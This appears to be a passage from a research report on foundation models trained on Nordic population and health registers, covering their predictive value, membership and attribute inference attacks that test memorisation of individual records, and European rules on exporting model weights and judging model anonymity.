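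The transformer did well to come close to the winning model without anyone choosing its variables. But pre-training on 19 million sequences did not put it ahead of a model that used a hundred hand-picked variables. Even the winning model was far from reliable. In a typical group of 1,000 people, of whom about 150 had a child, it would flag about 175 people and be right about 96 of them.

Limits on memory and time restricted Llama's life stories to about three pages each, and the organisers accept that more computing power might change the result. However, very different methods got similar scores, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of new parents, which suggests that the registers lacked the necessary information. The organisers also ran a parallel contest with survey data, where the best model had only about 1,000 people with known outcomes to learn from. When they tested both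 winners on the same survey participants, the survey model made smaller errors, largely because participants had been asked whether they intended to have children, which tax records don't show.

The Swedish study of hip fractures compared models on a health outcome. Its traditional method was Cox regression, which describes a person's risk at time $t$ as

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n}$$

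Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline risk shared by everyone, each $x$ is a fact about the person, such as age, and each $\beta$ is a fitted weight. The deep model, DeepSurv, replaces the sum in the exponent with the output of a neural network, which can capture combinations that a sum would miss. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, DeepSurv with 2,500 predictors had an AUC of 0.89 for fractures within one year. Cox regression reached 0.87, with similar results for 35 and 400 predictors.

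Most of the benefit therefore came from using the registries at all. Swedish clinics now focus on people who have recently broken a bone, a rule that would have caught 12% of the hip fractures in the next two years. The registry model caught 84%, but it flagged a great many people. Among women aged 65 to 79, a version set to catch 80% would flag 344,201 women, of whom 4,513, or about one in 76, would break a hip within two years.

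A Cox model with 35 predictors is also much easier to share, because it consists of a few dozen numbers and a baseline curve that anyone can inspect. But the team found those 35 predictors by searching 139,980 variables in the records of 886,362 people. A simple model greatly reduces what has to leave the secure environment, though researchers may still need broad data to choose its variables.

### Many tasks and few cases

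Simple methods are strongest on single tasks with many known outcomes, such as predicting births or hip fractures. Supporters of foundation models expect them to help more in other settings, because one round of pre-training can serve many tasks and a pre-trained model might learn a new task from only a few labelled cases (people whose outcome is already known).

Delphi-2M is the best evidence on how a single model performs across many tasks. It matched several specialised risk scores and generally had higher AUCs than another machine learning method that predicts hundreds of the same diseases from 67 biomarkers. No research group would build 1,000 risk scores by hand, but a computer could automatically fit 1,000 boosted-tree models to the same diagnosis histories. The developers did not report a comparison with such models.

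There is less evidence on how well these models perform with few cases. Savcisens and colleagues fine-tuned life2vec on survey responses from 9,794 Danes to predict how strongly they agreed with ten statements about being outgoing. The model did better than the recurrent network on four statements, by a statistically significant margin, and no better than guessing on one.

A Norwegian experiment had far fewer cases. Wolford (2026), in *Implementation of foundation models in the Trøndelag Health Study*, used a model pre-trained on 55 million American patient records to summarise the diagnoses of 47,608 Norwegians. A simple classifier using those summaries predicted heart failure within a year with an AUC of 0.80, even though only 398 people developed it. That result is hard to judge because heart failure becomes much more common with age, and Wolford did not report how well age and sex alone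 would have predicted it in the same people. Like the Danish test of Delphi-2M, the experiment weakens the argument for national training, since the model that produced the summaries was not trained on Norwegian records.

One result from the Dutch contest favours very large registers. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. When the organisers limited the register model to variables also in the survey, training it on 500,000 people did not improve the score, but training it on all 4 million or so raised it to 0.65. The test group had only 395 people, so a handful of births could account for much of the difference.

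A Swedish project running from March 2026 to April 2027 should provide a better test. Researchers at Lund University will train a foundation model on register data up to fixed dates, test it on later covid outcomes, and compare it with conventional models trained under the same restrictions, according to *Foundation Models on Nationwide Registers for Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), an entry in the project database of NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation. At the start of a pandemic hardly anyone has had the disease, so there is almost no data to train conventional models on. If the foundation model clearly does better, that would be a strong argument for training one in advance, because permits, linkage and training take far too long to leave until hospitals are filling up.

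### How many people a model needs

Even if a foundation model is worth building, it may not need everyone's records. In the Swedish moving study, performance levelled off before 500,000 life stories. The winning Dutch model gained little from more than about 100,000 people. According to its model card, life2vec had 30 rounds of pre-training, each using 30,000 randomly chosen sequences. Pre-training therefore covered at most 900,000 people, or 40% of its training group.

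Rare diseases are the main reason to request data on a whole population instead of a sample. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 people contains about ten cases, while the whole Danish population contains about 600. The case for full-population data is therefore stronger for a model like Delphi-2M, which is meant to cover every disease, than for a model that predicts births or house moves.

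An office could settle much of this by experiment. It could first approve a random sample and ask the team to show how the large model's performance changes with sample size, and how it compares with that of boosted trees on the same data. If performance was still improving as the sample grew and the large model did better than the trees, the team would have good grounds to request more records. If not, most of the population could stay out of the training data, except for people whose lives appear in the sequences of sampled relatives.

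## What a trained model can reveal

Keeping people out of the training data protects them only if a model can reveal something about the people it was trained on. How much it can reveal depends on the model, the record and what the attacker already knows. Researchers testing models trained on hospital records have found faint traces of individual patients' data, but no reliable way to recover a particular patient's diagnoses. These tests are weaker evidence about people with rare records, who are most at risk.

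### Traces of a single record

A model has memorised something about Kirsten Holm if its weights hold a detail specific to her record, rather than a pattern it could have learned from other people. Nobody can find such details by reading the weights, so researchers test for them by trying to extract them. Researchers call these attempts attacks, even when a model's own developers make them.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
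|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Kirsten's record, or much of it | Whether her record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Part of her record | A missing fact, such as a psychiatric diagnosis |
| Extraction | Access to the model, and perhaps the start of a record | Some or all of a real training record |

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and the other two as stronger attacks. Extraction also depends on membership inference, because someone who gets a model like Delphi-2M to generate a plausible life history still has to find out whether it is a real person's. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of texts they never trained on, so even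 a close match can be a coincidence.

Training leaves traces because it lowers the model's loss on the training records. In the earlier example, the model's probability for Kirsten's torn muscle rose from 0.02 to 0.05. Part of such a gain comes from patterns that many people share, and part comes from training on this exact answer. Kirsten's record adds almost nothing when an event is common, because thousands of other records push the weights in the same direction, but it may be the only record from which the model can learn a rare sequence.

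*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical and experimental work that suggests a model may need to memorise some of its training data to reach the best possible accuracy. If the data contain one case of a rare pattern, a model that retains the case will do better when a second one appears.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest membership attack is to guess that any record with a low loss was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that labelled 92% of new images correctly. On an equal mix of training images and other images, the guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, they were right only 48% of the time. Those images were easy enough that the model would have had a low loss on them even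 without training on them. In a registry, the record of someone with a steady job and no hospital visits would have a low loss for the same reason.

The attack that Carlini and colleagues developed instead, the likelihood-ratio attack, corrects for how easy each record is. To test Kirsten's record, the attacker would:

1. Train many imitations of the model, called shadow models, on similar data, half of them with her record and half without.
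2. Measure each shadow model's loss on her record and fit one bell curve to the losses of each half.
3. Measure the real model's loss $\ell$ on her record and calculate how much better it fits the first curve than the second.

If the curves have means $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{in}$ and $\sigma_{out}$, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

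where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $\ell$. Suppose that the average loss is 3.0 for shadow models trained with Kirsten's record and 4.0 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the real model's loss is 3.1, then

$$\Lambda = e^{(0.9^2 - 0.1^2)/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = e^{1.6} \approx 5$$

A loss of 3.1 is about five times as likely if the model trained on Kirsten's record as if it didn't. But if one in ten of the people the attacker might test was in the training data, the odds that she was in it rise from 1:9 to about 5:9, which is a probability of only a little over a third.

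### Why false alarms matter so much

An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger it poses. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first would fully expose 2,000 people in a training set of two million.

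Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of people in the training data whom the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other people it wrongly flags). Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 100,000 were in the training data, and can set the threshold for flagging someone either loosely or strictly:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
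|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 10% | 50,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 900 | 85% |

The loose threshold finds ten times as many people as the strict one, but most of its flags are wrong. With the strict threshold, the attacker misses nearly everyone but can mostly trust the flags that remain.

Attacks are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that raises the true-positive rate by over 25% compared with strong earlier methods at low false-positive rates. A model that resists today's attacks may not resist later ones, and nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

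### What membership would reveal about a Dane

If a model were trained on everyone in Denmark, an attacker would learn nothing from finding out that a particular person's record was in the training data. With life2vec, the attacker would learn only that the person was a resident of working age with regular labour records, which their neighbours already know.

Fine-tuning can make membership of the training data sensitive. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that membership of a group of patients with a particular condition can reveal that someone has the condition, or at least that doctors examined them for it. Membership could therefore be harmless when a national model's developers share it, but become sensitive when a hospital fine-tunes the model on the records of, say, 6,000 people with schizophrenia.

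The danger then depends on what the attacker already believes. Suppose an attack finds 10% of the patients and wrongly flags 0.1% of other people. A stranger who somehow had the records of all six million Danes and tested each one would flag 600 patients and about 6,000 others, so any given flag would probably be wrong. But a former husband who already thought there was a 50% chance that Kirsten had schizophrenia could be 99% sure after a positive result. The hospital could weaken this inference by including many people without the condition in the fine-tuning data.

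For a model trained on the whole population, the main danger is attribute inference, and the likelihood-ratio test can be adapted to it. The attacker writes two versions of Kirsten's record, one with a psychiatric diagnosis and one without, and checks which one the model fits better than it would if it had not been trained on that version. The attacker already knows her record is in the training data, because everyone's is, and only needs to work out which version is there.

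### Memory or a good guess

One version may fit better only because it is medically more likely. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between medical inference and memorization. A model should suspect the disease in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

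Comparing a model with one trained without a person's record shows whether it has made an ordinary prediction about that person or memorised their data. Suppose a model gives Kirsten a 30% probability of depression. If a second model, trained without her record, gives 29%, the first has made an ordinary prediction, but if the second gives 2%, the first has memorised her diagnosis.

Many published attribute inference attacks rely on ordinary prediction. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared them with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills gaps in one record from patterns in similar records. Imputation needs no access to the model. In Texas hospital records, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right for 72% of patients, and imputation was also right for 72%. Two published attacks were right for 58% and 60%, and an improved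 attack that combined the model's output with imputation was right for 74%.

Having the weights helped more when the attacker had little other data. Jayaraman and Evans compared an attack that used the weights with imputation, which did not. For each method, they counted how many of the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic actually were. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation was right for 62 patients and the attack for 64. With only 50 records, imputation was right for 24 and the attack for 50. Much of what the weights revealed was therefore information about the population, which the attacker with 5,000 records already had.

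This limits what an opt-out can achieve. If a model has learned that a certain pattern of prescriptions and job losses usually goes with depression, anyone who knows those facts about Kirsten can use the model to guess her diagnosis, even if her own record was never in the training data. Some researchers regard such inferences as science, not a privacy problem. Jayaraman and Evans side with those who see a privacy problem whenever a model makes guesses about individuals more accurate. It hardly matters to someone refused insurance whether the guess came from their own record or from a general pattern. Leaving Kirsten out of the training data prevents the model from memorising her record, but only limits on who may use the model, and for what, protect her from its predictions.

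### How much a larger dataset helps

Each person's influence on a model shrinks as the dataset grows, and researchers in Helsinki and Kyoto have measured how fast. For a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned pre-trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models. The attack's advantage, meaning the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR), followed a power law in $S$, the number of training examples in each class:

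$$\log(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = -\beta_S \log S - \beta_0$$

At the higher false-positive rates tested, $\beta_S$ was about 0.5, so an attacker's advantage halves when the number of examples quadruples. A simplified model, in which the classifier just averages the examples in each class, explains this value. Adding one example shifts the average by an amount proportional to $1/S$, while the random choice of the other examples shifts it by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. The attacker has to detect the first shift against the second, and the ratio of the first to the second is proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$.

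The most exposed examples gained much less. For the most vulnerable image, the slope was only about 0.27, so halving the advantage takes about 13 times as many examples. Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated to estimate how much data would limit the attack as effectively as various levels of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about each person's influence. The table converts those levels into the share of training examples that an attack could find while wrongly flagging 10% of others. Random guessing would find 10%.

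| Upper limit on the share found | Examples needed per class, average case | Examples needed per class, most exposed case |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 160 | 7 million |
| 21% | 360 | 35 million |
| 16% | 1,100 | 260 million |
| 13% | 5,400 | 5.5 billion |

Denmark has six million people, so it cannot supply seven million examples of anything. Even in the average case, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the weakest of these four levels of protection requires 19,000 examples per class. A disease that affects one Dane in 10,000 has only about 600 patients in the country.

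These figures are a rough guide for registries because they come from image models and long extrapolations. The largest difference is that teams like the one behind life2vec train their models from scratch on registry data, which probably makes those models less safe than the figures suggest. Tobaben and colleagues found that their formula underestimated the leakage from image models trained from scratch, and they warn that the power law might not hold at all for large networks trained that way. In *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, co-author Antti Honkela concludes that developers using personal data need technical protection such as differential privacy and can't rely on the size of their datasets.

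Other studies find that the risk is uneven. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that the smallest subgroups were the most exposed to membership inference in every dataset and model it covers. According to *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), attribute inference can perform poorly over a whole dataset and still be accurate for a few groups. For medical images, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites a large audit in which the risk was concentrated in a small share of patients and rose with model capacity.

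Some registry models look fairly safe in terms of capacity, because they have too few weights to store much about everyone in their training data. Delphi-2M has about five weights per person, and the Dutch fertility transformer has fewer than one for every two life sequences. Models this small could still store a good deal about a few people. The Llama model in the same Dutch contest had 8 billion weights, more than 1,000 for each resident in the data.

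### Tests on models of hospital records

The closest evidence for registries comes from models trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. In their 2025 study, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record from a prompt. They removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, gave the model the rest of the first part of a record, and had it generate many continuations. They flagged a patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of these. The results for mental health conditions, which about 6% of patients had, were as follows:

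| Prompt | Patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who had a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age | 0 | – |
| First 10 codes | 8 | 89% |
| First 20 codes | 11 | 73% |
| First 50 codes | 202 | 72% |

An attacker who knows 50 codes from someone's hospital record can sometimes learn a psychiatric diagnosis from the model, while one who knows only the person's age learns nothing. Much of what the model reveals could be sound medical inference. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It is harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations of a prompt about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged from the emergency department.

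To test whether the model was recalling individual patients or inferring from general patterns, the team changed only the ages in such prompts. In the two cases they present in detail, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that had memorised a patient with an unusual combination of codes might give the same answer whatever the age.

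Tonekaboni and colleagues also looked at diagnoses and procedures that appear only once in the training data. They prompted the model with the patient's age and the rare code. The results for two codes, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, worried them. Each code points directly to the sensitive category that the test was meant to uncover, so a doctor could have made the same inference without the model. The test therefore found no clear leak about a patient with a rare condition, but it did not rule one out, since an acquaintance may know far more than an age and a single diagnosis. A membership test on 10,000 patients found no significant difference between those in the training data and others, though it relied on the model's own confidence, without shadow models for comparison.

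Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared a model's performance on patients in its training data with its performance on patients left out of it. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on 228,508 patients from the same database, or about 217 weights per patient. In one test, the model had to reproduce 100 tokens from the middle of a record. Its accuracy rose for both groups as it was given more of the record. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, its accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in the training data.

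In another test, the team took 300 patients with depression from each group and prompted the model with the shortest opening of each patient's record that distinguished it from every other record in the training data. The model then generated 20 continuations per patient. If it had memorised these records, depression should have appeared more often for the patients it had trained on.

In the most informative test, Stibbe and colleagues randomly assigned each patient a label, A or B, added it to the end of the record and trained a second model on the labelled records. They then measured how well the model recovered the label from the rest of the record. Because no medical knowledge could predict the label, the model could do better than chance only by memorizing it.

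| Test | Patients in the training data | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that mention depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Recovery of the random label (AUC) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| The same, for a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The main model did slightly better than chance on the labels of patients it had trained on. It had therefore retained some information about individual patients, but too little to be of much use to anyone trying to learn about a particular patient. The overfitted model shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

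Like most such results, these are averages. If the main model had perfectly memorised the labels of 0.1% of patients, about 230 people, and nothing about the others, the AUC would have been only about 0.501. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues for patient-level audits because good average scores can hide the memorisation of a few people. Stibbe and colleagues also chose depression partly because it is common. Their results are reassuring about a typical patient but provide little evidence about the risk to someone whose disease only three others in the database have.

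Models of free text can memorise far more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports tests in which models received 50 tokens of a training text and had to continue it. On clinical notes from an earlier version of the Boston database, the medical model Me-LLaMA had a 30-token memorisation rate of 15.32%, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2, the general model it was built on. Some of this may be standard phrasing that hospitals repeat in thousands of notes. The result still matters for projects that train language models on registry records, like the Swedish one. The texts in these projects follow fixed templates, so an auditor would have to check whether a model reproduced the facts about a person or only the wording around them.

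### The case that the attacks are overrated

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that researchers and regulators take membership inference attacks too seriously. They examined 13 influential attacks across 61 attack-dataset combinations and asked whether each attack would work on a model that somebody might really deploy.

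| Condition | How many met it |
|---|---|
| The model is at most 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of 50 |
| At least 95% of flags are right when one in ten candidates was in the training data | 16 of 61 |
| The attack does not need a great deal of computing | 5 of 13 attacks |

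No combination met all four conditions. A related study, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), retested the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. The attack was considerably weaker against these models, and the people it flagged changed from one training run to the next. The ranking of people from most to least exposed was more stable.

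Jebreel and colleagues also argue that, however good the attacks become, an attacker can be certain of a secret fact about someone only under three conditions. The training data must be exhaustive, meaning that they cover the whole population. The secret value must be unique, meaning that no other record matches what the attacker knows but has a different value. And the attacker must rely only on knowledge that a real person could plausibly have. If the data are not exhaustive, a matching record might belong to somebody else, so people can deny that it is theirs. Exhaustive data make membership inference pointless, because everyone already knows who is in them. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox and conclude that developers should not sacrifice accuracy to defend against these attacks unless their data meet the conditions.

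### Whether registries meet the conditions

Most datasets fail these conditions, but population registries come close to meeting all of them. They are exhaustive by design, and Jebreel and colleagues give a national census as an example of exhaustive data. Their records are also detailed enough to be unique. Four ordinary facts about Kirsten usually match only her row, so there is no other matching record with a different diagnosis. Someone could plausibly have the required knowledge, because many people who know Kirsten would know those facts.

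The paradox is therefore less comforting for a registry than for most datasets. Nobody needs a membership test on a model of the whole population, but an attacker can still compare versions of Kirsten's record with and without a diagnosis, and she cannot plausibly claim that the matching record is someone else's.

Training on a random sample would restore some of that deniability, and Jebreel and colleagues recommend sampling as a protection, but the sample would have to be fairly small. About 70% of the people who met life2vec's criteria were in its training group, compared with the one in ten that the review assumes. In one of the combinations that Jebreel and colleagues examined, the likelihood-ratio attack found 4.1% of a model's training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in ten was in the training data, 82% of the records it flagged would be training records,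 and the attack would fail the review's test of reliability. That share would rise to 99% if 70% of candidates were in the training data.

The argument that attacks fail against well-fitted models is stronger, and Stibbe and colleagues' results support it. But a small gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data doesn't guarantee safety. Preen and Smith note in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (2025) that overfitting is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can be vulnerable without it. In experiments on neural networks, reported in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), they found that the gap was a weak and inconsistent predictor of the likelihood-ratio attack's success at low false-positive rates.

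The review's own figures include an awkward case in which an attack identified 2.13% of an image model's training examples with no false positives, although the model was only 7.5 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. The case did not meet the review's conditions because the model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the best available and the attack needed a lot of computing. If the images had been medical records, neither shortcoming would have made the exposure much less serious for the people identified.

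The computing needed for an attack does little to protect small models. By the earlier estimate, one pass of training for a model the size of the Dutch transformer takes 76 minutes on a graphics processor, so 64 shadow models would take about three and a half days. But outsiders lack the data. To imitate life2vec well, they would need a great many Danish life sequences, and nearly everyone who can use such data is already inside a secure research environment, where reading a record is easier than attacking a model. An outsider would have to use cruder attacks or shadow models trained on another country's records. The registry's own office has the right data, so it could test a model far more thoroughly than most attackers could, and before any of them had a copy.

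## Whether a trained model may be released

The office that holds a registry could test a model before releasing a copy, but it would have to decide what counts as passing. Its existing export rules are little help because they require a minimum number of people behind each cell of a table, and a model's weights don't correspond to separate groups of people that could be counted this way.

The minimum of 3 or 5 people that Danish offices require behind a number is a poor test of whether a trained model may be released, because nearly every model would pass. Any of the 19 million life sequences used to train the Dutch fertility model may have affected any one of its 8 million weights, so a researcher could argue that each weight is based on millions of people. By the same argument, the model that Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients would pass, yet their test recovered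 the random labels perfectly. Inspecting the weights by hand would not help either. At one weight per second, checking the Dutch model would take three months of continuous work, and the checker would learn nothing about any person from values such as −0.0382.

### What the offices tell researchers

Statistics Denmark's page on transfers does not mention trained models. The lack of a permitted file format for weights probably stops most exports, but a determined researcher could write them to a plain text file. At ten characters per weight, the Dutch model would fill about 80 megabytes, which is large enough that staff would check the file, but only after it had left. They would have to decide whether it contained microdata, which the office defines as data related to single observations. No weight belongs to a single observation, but the office also forbids exporting anything from which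 someone could recognise a person indirectly, and it tells users who are in doubt not to transfer the file. A cautious team would therefore leave its model on the server, although the rules could be read as allowing its export.

The Danish Health Data Authority (Sundhedsdatastyrelsen) is stricter. Its 2025 export rules do not mention models either, but they require that staff can check every file. Nobody can check a file of model weights in the way the authority intends, even though anyone can open it. The authority's user agreement also bars users from taking home source data or derived datasets, directly or indirectly. If someone could recover real records from a model, exporting it would be an indirect way of taking those records home.

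Finland's statistics office comes closest to a general permission. Statistics Finland's *Dataskydd vid distansanvändning och kontrollförfarandet för resultat* (2024) allows researchers to publish a whole regression model if it is based on at least 10 observations. They may generally also publish the numerical results of more complicated statistical models, provided that the results are based on enough observations and the model does not trace one person or company over time. This rule was presumably written with a page of coefficients in mind, but read literally, it would also allow the release of a foundation model trained on data about five million Finns.

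Other Finnish rules could prevent a model's release. Statistics Finland's *Tilastokeskuksen tutkijapalveluiden säännöt* (2026) prohibit results that have any possibility of revealing individual-level data. Its *Output checking process in FIONA*, the guide to exports from its remote-access system, limits exports to a few files meant for publication. Staff check all of a new user's files before releasing them. After several approved requests, users can move to random checks and receive their files immediately, so an experienced modeller may face less scrutiny than a new one.

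Findata has a procedure specifically for models, which began with a case in January 2023. Findata told an expert group at the health ministry that it had to verify whether a model was anonymous. According to the minutes (STM, 2023), the group considered models trained on the text of patient records high-risk, because the text identifies people even without names. It did not have enough information to settle the case, but it rated the model high-risk and told Findata to develop a process. One suggestion was to release the model only into another closed environment. The group put the subject on its list again for the following year (STM, 2024).

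Findata eventually adopted a questionnaire. Applicants must describe how they built the model and how people will use it, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE. Attack testing is one of many questions. The questionnaire is a sensible start, but answers from the people who want to export the model are not strong evidence that it is safe.

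The question is less settled in Sweden. Brännvall and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry that found uncertainty because there are no general guidelines for testing whether people can be re-identified from data. The problem does not arise on Norway's microdata.no because users cannot train their own networks there.

British environments have dealt with more requests of this kind. HIC Services, which runs one of them, may ask users to complete an AI triage form when a project starts, according to its guidance, *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*. This is much better than finding out about the model only when someone wants to export it. Since March 2026, researchers in eastern England have had a written procedure for assessing a model's privacy risks before export, the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model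 Disclosure Control SOP* (2026).

### When a model counts as anonymous

The law asks whether a model is personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit together, did not accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, requires a case-by-case assessment. In the opinion's Finnish text, EDPB (2025), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

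- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment uses the GDPR's usual standard, which considers the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person. Its conclusion has to hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough.

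Some models count as personal data without any test. According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide from the French data protection authority, the Board puts a model in this category if its makers specifically designed it to produce or infer information about people in its training set. The Board had in mind cases such as a model tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, but its wording could also cover national health models. FINe-Health aims to predict disease for every living person in Finland, and nearly all of them would be in its training data. Its developers could reply that the model makes predictions from a record that a doctor supplies, and would do the same for a newcomer from Estonia who was not in the training data. That is probably the better reading of the rule, though a service that looked up Finns by identity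 number would make it much harder to defend.

The Board went further in its Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation, a draft that it adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and may still change. As Brännvall and colleagues explain, the draft applies three criteria to any supposedly anonymous data, including models. Nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or draw an inference about the person that relies on their own data. The inference criterion matters most for models.

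The draft tests whether an inference about a person relies on that person's data by using the same comparison as in the earlier depression example. Let $D$ be the training data, $D'$ the same data without Kirsten Holm's records, and $A$ the training process. Someone sees the model $A(D)$ and forms a belief about whether Kirsten has had depression, then does the same with $A(D')$. If the two beliefs differ significantly, the inference relies on her data.

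This definition of memorisation is good, but it omits what a model can reveal about Kirsten from general patterns. An office that releases an anonymous model has therefore not addressed how an insurer might use the model's predictions.

### The French checklist

CNIL has published the most practical method so far. CNIL has no authority in the Nordic countries, but its method builds on the Board's opinion, which Nordic authorities also follow. The developer first looks for signs that a model may have memorised data about individuals. Several of these signs apply to the life-course models described earlier.

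| Warning sign | In life-course models |
|---|---|
| Precise data, such as exact dates | life2vec records events to the day |
| Rare or unusual people | Unavoidable when the data cover a whole country |
| Repeated data | The Dutch sequences include events from the lives of parents and partners |
| Many weights for the amount of data | Not the small Dutch transformer, but certainly the Llama model |
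| A function that generates data like the training data | Delphi-2M generates life histories, life2vec does not |

A single warning sign can be reason enough to run attack tests on a model. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from air pollution, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so those patients stand out, and the model should be tested for that reason alone. Under CNIL's method, a registry model would almost always need testing. The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a model is safe.

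The developer should then try attacks in order of difficulty. If one succeeds, the developer can either work out which kinds of data it exposed or stop testing and assume that all the training data is at risk. In the flowchart from CNIL (2026), a tested model falls outside data protection law only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for each type of personal data.

In Denmark's regulatory sandbox, authorities advise companies on new AI products. One of these companies, BrainCapture, wanted to automate the interpretation of EEGs, which record electrical activity in the brain. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Slutrapport for sandkasseforløb med BrainCapture ApS* treats the status of the recordings and the status of AI models as separate questions. A registry team should do the same, since pseudonymised training data can produce either an anonymous model or one that is personal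 data.

### Anonymous for whom?

In *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) calls identifiability a "foundational yet contentious criterion" of European data protection law. Much of the dispute is over whether the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It gave each comment a code, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Under the ruling, if a recipient cannot identify the people concerned, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. They remain personal for whoever holds the key, and the Board still had to tell the commenters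 where their comments would be sent.

This ruling helps where the key to the code is the only way to identify a person, which is seldom true of a life sequence. A company that trains a model on coded registry data might rely on the ruling because it never sees the key, but it can usually pick out Kirsten's row from a few ordinary facts.

Under the draft guidelines, data can be anonymous for some holders but not for others, and there are two ways to assess this. A contextual assessment considers each recipient's own means of identifying people. A simplified assessment ignores differences between recipients and so errs on the side of caution. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified assessment the natural choice for model weights that anyone might obtain, and the contextual one suitable for a known recipient with controls like those of the original environment.

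A hospital has security staff and a duty of confidentiality, which make it a strong candidate as a known recipient, but it also holds medical records that could be used to infer other facts about its patients. An employee of the hospital in Odense, for example, could enter Kirsten's medical file into a model like life2vec and try different incomes or jobs until one fitted suspiciously well. A contextual assessment that considered only the hospital's security and confidentiality would miss this risk.

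### What follows if a model is personal data

A model that is not anonymous can still be legal, but everyone who holds or uses it must comply with the GDPR, including a hospital that downloads it and a software company that builds it into a product. CNIL lists the main duties as having a lawful basis, informing people, letting them exercise their rights and keeping the model secure.

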